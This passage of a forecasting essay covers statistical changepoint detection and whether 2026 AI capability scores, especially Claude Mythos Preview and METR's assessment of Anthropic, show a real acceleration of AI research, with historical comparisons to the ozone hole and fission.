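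The method also assumes that data from before a change doesn't help predict what comes after it. This assumption suits rock layers better than AI progress, where the old growth rate continues after a lasting jump. Forecasters can build that continuing growth rate into the method, since it works with different models of the data. Adams and MacKay also applied it to the variability of share prices in the 1970s and the rate of fatal coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962.

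### Stopping outliers from setting off the alarm

Many changepoint methods search for the set of breaks that minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus a fixed penalty for each break. The penalty keeps them from adding breaks to fit every small fluctuation, but an outlier can be so extreme that adding breaks around it reduces the squared residuals by more than the added penalty. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) solves this by capping how much any single observation can add to the total.

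Suppose the penalty for starting a new trend is 20, measured in units of the usual variance. If the newest model is six standard deviations above the old trend, keeping it on that trend adds a loss of 36, so an ordinary method reports a change straight away. If the loss from each model is capped at 9, one such model isn't enough to trigger a change, and neither are two, whose combined loss is 18. Three have a combined loss of 27, which exceeds the penalty, so the method reports a change if their scores are close enough for one new level to fit them all.

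Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the capped method on the rock measurements that Adams and MacKay had used. The probe had sometimes malfunctioned and recorded very low values, and most earlier analyses, including Adams and MacKay's, had used a version with those readings removed. On the raw data, the capped method detected the obvious changes without marking the faulty readings as new layers.

The method was also slower to detect changes. With the paper's settings (a cap of 4 and a penalty of 70), a new layer had to last at least 18 readings before the method could recognise it. Most changes took 21 to 27 readings to detect, and the last, less pronounced one took 40. A higher cap would shorten the wait but give outliers more influence. The method can also misclassify a short regime as a group of outliers, as it did in one of the simulations. Waiting for 21 more readings is practical for a driller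 who has thousands, but it would take years for a forecaster who sees only a handful of comparable frontier models a year.

### False alarms and delay

No setting avoids this trade-off. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with CUSUM, a procedure that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Each observation adds to the total if it is more probable after a change than before one, and subtracts from it otherwise. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold.

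In a simulated example, the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm went off 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay with a well-chosen threshold is roughly:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

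$\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per observation, and $D$ is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. For normally distributed data whose average shifts by $d$ standard deviations, $D$ is $d^2/2$. This gives the following delays, in numbers of models:

| Size of the shift | One false alarm per 100 models | One false alarm per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3 | 3.5 |
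| 1 standard deviation | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Half a standard deviation | 37 | 55 |

A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect, while allowing ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only a third. Large jumps are therefore fairly quick to confirm. Judging by Epoch's prediction interval, ECI scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points around their trend, so o1's residual of 8 points was between two and three standard deviations. A lasting jump of that size should take only two or three models to detect.

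A faster slope takes longer to detect. If growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year, the extra growth needs four or five months just to equal the ordinary scatter. Ho and colleagues' automatic test found a doubled growth rate sooner, but it also gave frequent false alarms.

### Did AI progress speed up?

In its April 2026 study, which found a jump and a faster rate for reasoning models, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best predicted data that had not been used to fit them, rather than testing for a break. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a more flexible curve can fit past data better just by following the noise.

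Epoch used four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice problems for a US school competition. The fourth came from WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

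The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third could bend once, at a date chosen by computer. The other five steepened gradually: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the early data and recorded how badly it predicted the later data. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process until it reached the end of the record. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles what a forecaster would have experienced at the time. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024, before the first reasoning models. Epoch calculated errors for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12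 months, and had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main criterion.

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch's broad conclusions held in all four versions of the data it tested. One version, for example, used only record-setting models, and another drew a line between successive records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Epoch also removed observations to see whether the ranking changed, and several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the top-ranked option on individual measures. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate, or for a sudden change rather than a gradual one.

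On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the speed-up is narrower than the ECI suggests. Another possible reason is that the record from before reasoning models may be too short to reveal a break even if one occurred, in which case WeirdML is weak evidence either way.

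The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects. Hansen's problem also partly applies to the winning curve. Epoch didn't search for a break date, but people singled out reasoning models as a category partly because they did so well. Testing the curve on later data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

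### When people react too much or too little

Most people who see a surprising score don't run any of these tests. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how well people detect lasting changes unaided. Participants saw balls drawn from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, the experiment might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. The researchers told participants the chance of a switch and the mix in each urn, which was enough to calculate the right answer.

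In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each of ten draws. The mixes ranged from 60/40, which made the balls noisy signals, to 90/10, which made them precise ones. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. With the most precise signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by about 23 percentage points, but people raised it by about 12. With the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, the estimate should have risen by about 6 points, but people raised it by about 2. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and did so most when signals were precise and switches were frequent.

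A second experiment, with 32 students, used sequences chosen so that the correct probability of a switch was nearly the same in every condition. The students now overestimated that probability when signals were noisy and switches rare, and underestimated it when signals were precise and switches common. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people focus on the signal in front of them and give too little weight to how reliable such signals are and how often things change.

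The third experiment asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball, for 9 cents per correct answer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for an ideal Bayesian, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average in the noisiest and most stable condition, but waited until it was 90% in the most precise and least stable one.

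People forecasting from time series show the same pattern. In the *Demand Forecasting Behavior* laboratory experiment, they overreacted to forecast errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was unstable. The bias did more harm when the series was stable.

A forecaster is therefore most likely to overreact when a surprising score follows a long steady trend and is imprecise. Cotra may have done this when she revised her forecast from 24 hours to more than 100 after a measurement with a very wide interval, although she had other evidence too. Underreaction becomes more likely once trends start to change often and the evidence is clear. AI forecasters have a harder task than Massey and Wu's participants, because nobody tells them how often the trend changes or how noisy the newest score is.

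The form of the question also mattered. People mostly reacted too little when they stated a probability and too much when they had to choose a colour. Massey and Wu suggest that people anchor on their previous estimate and adjust it in small steps, which a choice between two options doesn't allow. If forecasters do the same, they could be too slow to raise their stated probability of a speed-up and too quick to switch to a new trend line.

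## Was Claude Mythos Preview an outlier or the start of faster progress?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. By November there was good evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably to about twice its old rate. Almost none of that evidence existed in April, and Anthropic has kept much of it secret.

### April: a score above the line

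Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, the company's version of Epoch's capability index. Anthropic combined Epoch's public scores with its own test results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch and most of the benchmarks were internal. Because only a few models and tests connected the two sets, AECI scores can't be compared with public ones.

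Anthropic measured the speed of progress using each of its models' best scores, leaving out any model that didn't set a new company record. It then calculated three slope ratios, one with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

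Much of this difference is arithmetic. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. Suppose the level simply rose by 5.8 points and the underlying rate never changed. If a forecaster measures growth from a model on the old line to Mythos Preview, $t$ years later, the slope ratio is:

$$1 + \frac{5.8}{13.6\,t}$$

The slope ratio is about 3.6 starting from Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and about 2.2 starting from Opus 4.5, more than four months earlier. Anthropic's figures differ because it fitted lines through several models. A one-off jump would therefore have produced a ratio above 2 in April even if growth had not sped up. The ratio would then have fallen gradually to about 1.4 after a year.

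Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held up. It also rebuilt the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. This is a good check because tests for acceleration produce many false alarms. Anthropic called the ratio relatively stable but acknowledged that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

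Anthropic's biggest worry was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure how far it surpassed older models. Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The refits show how much the score depends on which of these benchmarks are included, but not how the model would have done on harder ones that Anthropic didn't have.

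Based on the evidence in April, Mythos Preview was probably above the old trend, though it was unclear by how much. Anthropic said it didn't know whether later models would continue the faster rate.

### Why Anthropic doubted that AI was the cause

Anthropic was looking for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its safety policy has a capability threshold for this, which it described roughly as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking the bend in April did not reflect a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI.

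The most direct reason was that Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the AI models of the time had given them little help. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. But Anthropic considered the advances too sensitive to describe, and said that of its reasons, this was the one it could least support in public.

Anthropic also pointed out that a measurement of past progress can't show what a new model will do. If AI helped build Mythos Preview, that help came from older models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would show up only in its successors. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the speed-up, but it doesn't show that AI played no part.

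Anthropic also thought the productivity gains were too small to double overall progress, because researchers need computing power as well to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40-fold. Finally, staff had claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller when Anthropic checked them.

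The productivity argument depends on how research effort turns into progress. A simple assumption is a power law:

$$\text{speed-up in progress} = u^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $u$ is the uplift in researchers' productivity and $\varepsilon$ measures how much progress depends on it. If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double the pace of progress, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a fourfold uplift would make it about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, in which case an uplift of less than sixfold would double the pace. Nobody had measured $\varepsilon$ well enough to determine which estimate was closer.

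Anthropic relied most on its judgement from daily use that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

The following month, METR (2026) criticised similar reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the staff survey cited there provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. The same objection applies to the April argument, because a company could double its rate of progress without replacing any senior researchers.

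### Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, within the normal error. This looked like good evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off.

In the made-up example with two models, a first residual of 6 followed by a second of 1 left an 83% chance that the first score was wrong. But that calculation assumed the models were comparable, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 weren't. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models above the Opus line. Opus 4.7 scored lower, so it didn't set a record and didn't enter the slope ratio. It also came too early to have benefited much from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using only since 24 February. Its score showed that Anthropic's models had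 not all improved together, but not whether the next model in Mythos Preview's class would fall back to the old trend.

One outside analyst who examined the AECI figures that spring concluded that the jump was probably an outlier, perhaps because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. The analyst also calculated what would happen if progress stayed about three times as fast, which they didn't think was likely. Time horizons would double every month, growing from about 87 hours for Mythos Preview to more than five working years by the end of 2026.

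Other signs of acceleration were just as hard to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company had sped up. Capability trends can have the same problem when one developer overtakes another.

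### June and July: the jump was real, but its meaning was unclear

In June, better evidence emerged that the jump was not a measurement error. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

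Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Epoch traced part of the disagreement to a mix-up between versions: some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't separate the two models, but newer tests could. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the April version completed a simulated attack on an industrial system in three of ten attempts, although an early snapshot had failed at a similar task.

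Most of the benchmarks in the index measured how well models can exploit known weaknesses. The evidence on finding new ones was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding.

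The index made a measurement fault in the AECI much less likely, because outside organisations had run many of the tests. It gave little evidence about the slope, since one model seven months ahead of the trend is equally consistent with a lasting jump and with faster growth. Strength in cybersecurity also doesn't imply an equal lead in other subjects.

Two days before Epoch published its analysis, Anthropic released the comparable model that forecasters needed, a successor with a restricted version called Claude Mythos 5 and a general one called Claude Fable 5. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic describes their ability to do AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". On cybersecurity, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

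Whether that means a return to normal depends on which trendline Anthropic meant. A model on the trendline from before Mythos Preview would mean that the jump had been temporary, while a model on one drawn through Mythos Preview would mean that the higher level had lasted, and possibly the faster growth too. Readers who took "expected" to mean the old trendline were assuming that the jump had been temporary, which is what they were trying to find out.

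Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rated its AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, though still short of the threshold for dramatic acceleration. An Opus model had caught up with the larger class in about six weeks, at least on AI research. That made it harder to attribute the whole change to Mythos Preview's size, but Anthropic could have used its larger models to help train the smaller one.

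### The estimates rise

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's first time-horizon study, used this figure to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher could get done (Kwa, 2026). His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with the argument. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output isn't the same as doubling progress, for the reason Anthropic gave in April.

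In a new risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR saw the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

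Later system cards also contained higher estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. These estimates were not independent, since Anthropic made all of them and its models' records overlap. But if the jump had been a one-off, the measured slope ratio should have fallen over the following months, and it showed no sign of doing so.

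### November: METR looks inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most thorough study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took eleven weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

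METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment agreed.

The main public evidence was the AECI. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

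METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which is compatible with what Anthropic said in April about the human research behind Mythos Preview. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

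### What the unreleased models changed

Mowshowitz writes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress had not changed. METR's chart also included unreleased Anthropic models, which scored too high for that explanation.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year, close to what both Anthropic and METR found. Each explanation then predicts how far above the old line Anthropic's best models should be:

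| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a one-off | 5.8 points | 0 points |
| Lasting jump at Mythos Preview, old rate afterwards | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | 6.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Lasting jump, then growth 1.63 times as fast | 5.8 points | 10.5 points |

In April the last three explanations predicted almost the same score, which was also consistent with a one-off. By October the predictions ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through the year would also raise the slope fitted to that year to roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the old rate, depending on how the analyst fits the line. That slope ratio is below METR's central estimate of 1.9, but the upper end is inside METR's interval.

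The table's last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which the pseudonymous commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways. dprkay accepted that METR had ruled out a jump on its own, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well. That line and METR's differ by only about 3 points in October, and the error bars are too wide to tell which is right.

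The unreleased models also added less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would have. Two of them each shared a date with a public model, and dprkay thought they were other versions of the same underlying models. The versions in each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, each pair is closer to one observation than to two.

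dprkay's line for recent Opus models rose by almost 35 points a year, while the Mythos line rose by 27 to 29. The Opus models can't keep improving that fast without overtaking the larger Mythos models, so some of their improvement was probably catching up, perhaps by learning from the Mythos models' outputs. A forecaster who fitted a trend to Opus models alone would have overestimated how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

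### The evidence that nobody outside can see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say that it had relied on hidden evidence, but it could not publish its reasons for attributing so much of the current acceleration to AI.

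The redacted evidence probably favoured a speed-up, since METR drew on it in reaching that conclusion. That should raise an outsider's confidence somewhat, because METR had criticised Anthropic's arguments in May and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But it should count for less than evidence anyone can check. METR itself says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

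METR reviewed the August risk report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the warning sign may have been present for months before the public heard about it.

### How Cotra and Mowshowitz read it

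Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its hidden parts, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it might do so imminently.

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all the extra progress. Suppose they used to supply a share $s$ of the growth. To double the total, they must improve this many times as fast as before:

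$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Algorithmic progress would have to be 3 times as fast if algorithms used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

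Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12-fold, which Cotra thought fitted surprisingly well. But that figure is consistent with a wide range of speedups, since it would make progress about 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's assumptions from April and about 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's. METR's own criticism of staff surveys also still applies, because people who now do different work may find it hard to say how long it would have taken them without AI.

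Cotra argues that if better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI even sooner, the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. METR's main chart does not establish that progress is compounding. METR fitted one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper straight line after it. Compounding would make the later trend curve upwards, and there are too few models to tell whether it does.

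Mowshowitz drew similar conclusions but was less surprised. He thought outsiders should have expected METR's finding, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Others such as Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, had expected much less. A forecaster who had trusted the companies' warnings would have had less to revise in November, but those warnings had come with even less public evidence than METR's report.

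### Other possible causes

The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the overall frontier began to improve about twice as fast, mostly because of OpenAI, while Anthropic's own trend hardly changed. Anthropic had a similar twofold speed-up in late 2025, visible even in public ECI scores. nostalgebraist suspected that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic's coming about a year after OpenAI's.

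This explanation fits the timing well and would also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It does not easily explain why METR attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, but METR's reasons are not public. Both causes may have been at work, with reinforcement learning starting the speed-up and AI assistance sustaining it. That would be consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

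If Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI already used, Anthropic's growth should stay near 29 points a year, and OpenAI should not get a second speedup from that method. If AI research assistance is the main cause of the speedup, other companies with similar assistants should speed up too, and growth may keep getting faster.

Some Anthropic researchers had other explanations for the apparent acceleration. According to dprkay, two of the 11 whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. dprkay also suggested that the apparent acceleration might be partly noise that happened to match what people already expected.

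METR's result also has the same weakness as a test for a break at o1's release, because METR compared progress before and after October 2025, roughly when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval from any one of them.

### Fable 5.2 on the public scale

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on the public ECI, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch staff Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, a trend already steeper than the old one. They added that it was just one data point.

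Epoch's line for reasoning models was at about 141 when o1 appeared and rose by about 14 points a year, so by a rough calculation it would reach about 168 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above that, or about two standard deviations. This score alone is no more decisive than Mythos Preview's was in April. But Anthropic doesn't control the scale, and we would expect a score above the line if Anthropic's speed-up were continuing. The score is therefore some evidence of a lasting change, though it does little to identify the cause.

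### Which early judgements were sound?

Anthropic was right in April to call the score a departure from the trend without promising that the departure would continue. Nothing published since has overturned its claim that human research explained the gains it could identify, although outsiders still can't check it. Its estimate that doubling the rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold uplift now looks too high. Progress seems to have about doubled when staff were reporting only a 12-fold uplift, and METR thinks AI is the main reason. If both are roughly right, Anthropic's threshold for a dangerous speed-up was too high.

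It was reasonable in the spring to doubt that the pace of progress had permanently tripled. If time horizons had doubled every month from 87 hours in April, they would have reached almost 2,800 hours by September. GPT-6 Astra, released by then, had a horizon of about 40 hours. The extreme slope ratio of 4.3 should never have been used as a forecast, since it came from a gap of two months.

Calling Mythos Preview a probable outlier was more of a mistake, though an understandable one. The evidence available in April already made ordinary scatter unlikely, and Opus 4.7 was the wrong model to settle the question. A forecaster who treated both a lasting jump and a faster slope as possible, and waited for the next model of the same class, would have had much less to correct. By June, Epoch's cyber index had also made it hard to dismiss the jump as a fault in Anthropic's own measurements.

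The public could not have fixed the later errors by reasoning better. From August onwards, Anthropic had data on unreleased models and privately estimated the speed-up at close to 2, while outsiders had its statement that the speed-up was "not yet" that large. An outsider who weighed every published result correctly but trusted that statement would have been too confident that the threshold was some way off.

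## When have anomalies in other fields proved real, and when were they errors?

Anomalies in other fields have usually proved real when people with different equipment saw the same thing, and false when they didn't. Conflict with accepted theory has been a much poorer guide. Scientists were as surprised by the Antarctic ozone hole and nuclear fission, which were real, as by the faster-than-light neutrinos reported in 2011 and the LK-99 superconductor claimed in 2023, which were errors.

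### The ozone hole

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that the ozone layer above Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica, had thinned considerably each spring. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues wrote in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that October ozone was about 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73, and that no other season showed such a change. Models had predicted a worldwide loss of only about 1% a decade.

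A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to the popular story, its software threw out the low Antarctic readings as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared. Pukelsheim (1990) tried to trace the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the story came from a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

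The software kept the low readings but flagged any below 180 Dobson units as doubtful (about 300 units was normal for the season). It did this because it estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered 200 to 650 units, and its results were unreliable far outside that range (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*).

In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags suddenly rose. They ruled out a failing instrument fairly quickly, then compared the readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data they had. The station's reading was 300 units, while the satellite's was less than 180. Nobody knew yet that the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984 new South Pole data agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary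 to a conference due the following August, but Farman's paper came out first, in May.

Farman remembered it differently. In an interview quoted by a reader of Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The conference summary supports NASA's version, because the team submitted it about five months before Farman's paper appeared. But most of the other details come from members of the NASA team. NASA was also slow, and its processing ran about nine months behind. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values. The centre didn't manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed the question to the people who did.

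In mid-1984 there were good reasons to doubt the satellite. It was well past its one-year design life, its readings conflicted with those from a trusted station, and the models predicted almost no change. The best evidence in its favour was that its readings outside the Antarctic were normal, since a failing instrument would probably have given abnormal readings there too.

Antarctica had also produced misleading anomalies before. In 1956 the first spring ozone readings from Halley Bay were about 150 Dobson units lower than the physicist Gordon Dobson had expected. In a recollection reprinted by the British Antarctic Survey, he says he suspected an observer's mistake or a faulty instrument. The readings were right, but Dobson had based his expectation on an Arctic station, and the Antarctic has less ozone in early spring because stronger winds keep ozone-rich air out. Ozone had not fallen,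 so a forecaster who took the low readings for the start of a decline would also have been wrong.

Two years later a French station reported 110 to 120 units, as low as in the modern ozone hole, but it had used a photographic method that turned out to be unreliable. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, notes that several other Antarctic stations measured ozone that year with better instruments and saw nothing similar. Some people have since cited the French readings as evidence that the hole existed before industrial chemicals could have caused it.

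By August 1985 satellite maps had confirmed that the ozone loss covered all of Antarctica, but scientists still disagreed about the cause. Farman's team blamed chlorine from industrial chemicals, while others suggested a change in air currents or the solar cycle. These explanations fitted the same readings but implied different forecasts. If the solar cycle was responsible, ozone should recover within a few years, whereas the loss should grow as chlorine accumulated if Farman's team was right. Research flights in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was the cause.

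### Fission

Starting in 1934, physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons and found new radioactive substances. They assumed these were elements close to uranium, because every known nuclear reaction had changed an element by only one or two places in the periodic table. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in 1934 that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces. She had no experiment or theory to support this, and almost nobody followed it up.

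In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, thought they had made radium from uranium, which would already have been hard to explain. They had added barium to the solution to carry the tiny amount of radium, but then could not separate the two. When they checked their method with known radium, it separated from the barium as expected, so the new substance had to be barium, 36 places below uranium in the periodic table. In their January 1939 paper they wrote that as chemists they had to call it barium, but that they hesitated to accept a result that contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics.

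Hahn had already written to the physicist Lise Meitner, his former colleague, who had fled to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could behave like a drop of liquid and split in two. They estimated the energy of the fragments from their electrical repulsion and again from the mass lost in the split, and both times got about 200 million electronvolts, which was enough to detect easily. Frisch detected the bursts of energy in Copenhagen in mid-January, and several American laboratories did so within days of hearing the news at the end of the month.

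The barium result sharply contradicted theory, but Hahn and Strassmann's test with known radium had already ruled out the most likely chemical error. The new explanation also made a prediction that physicists could test with existing equipment.

### Challenger

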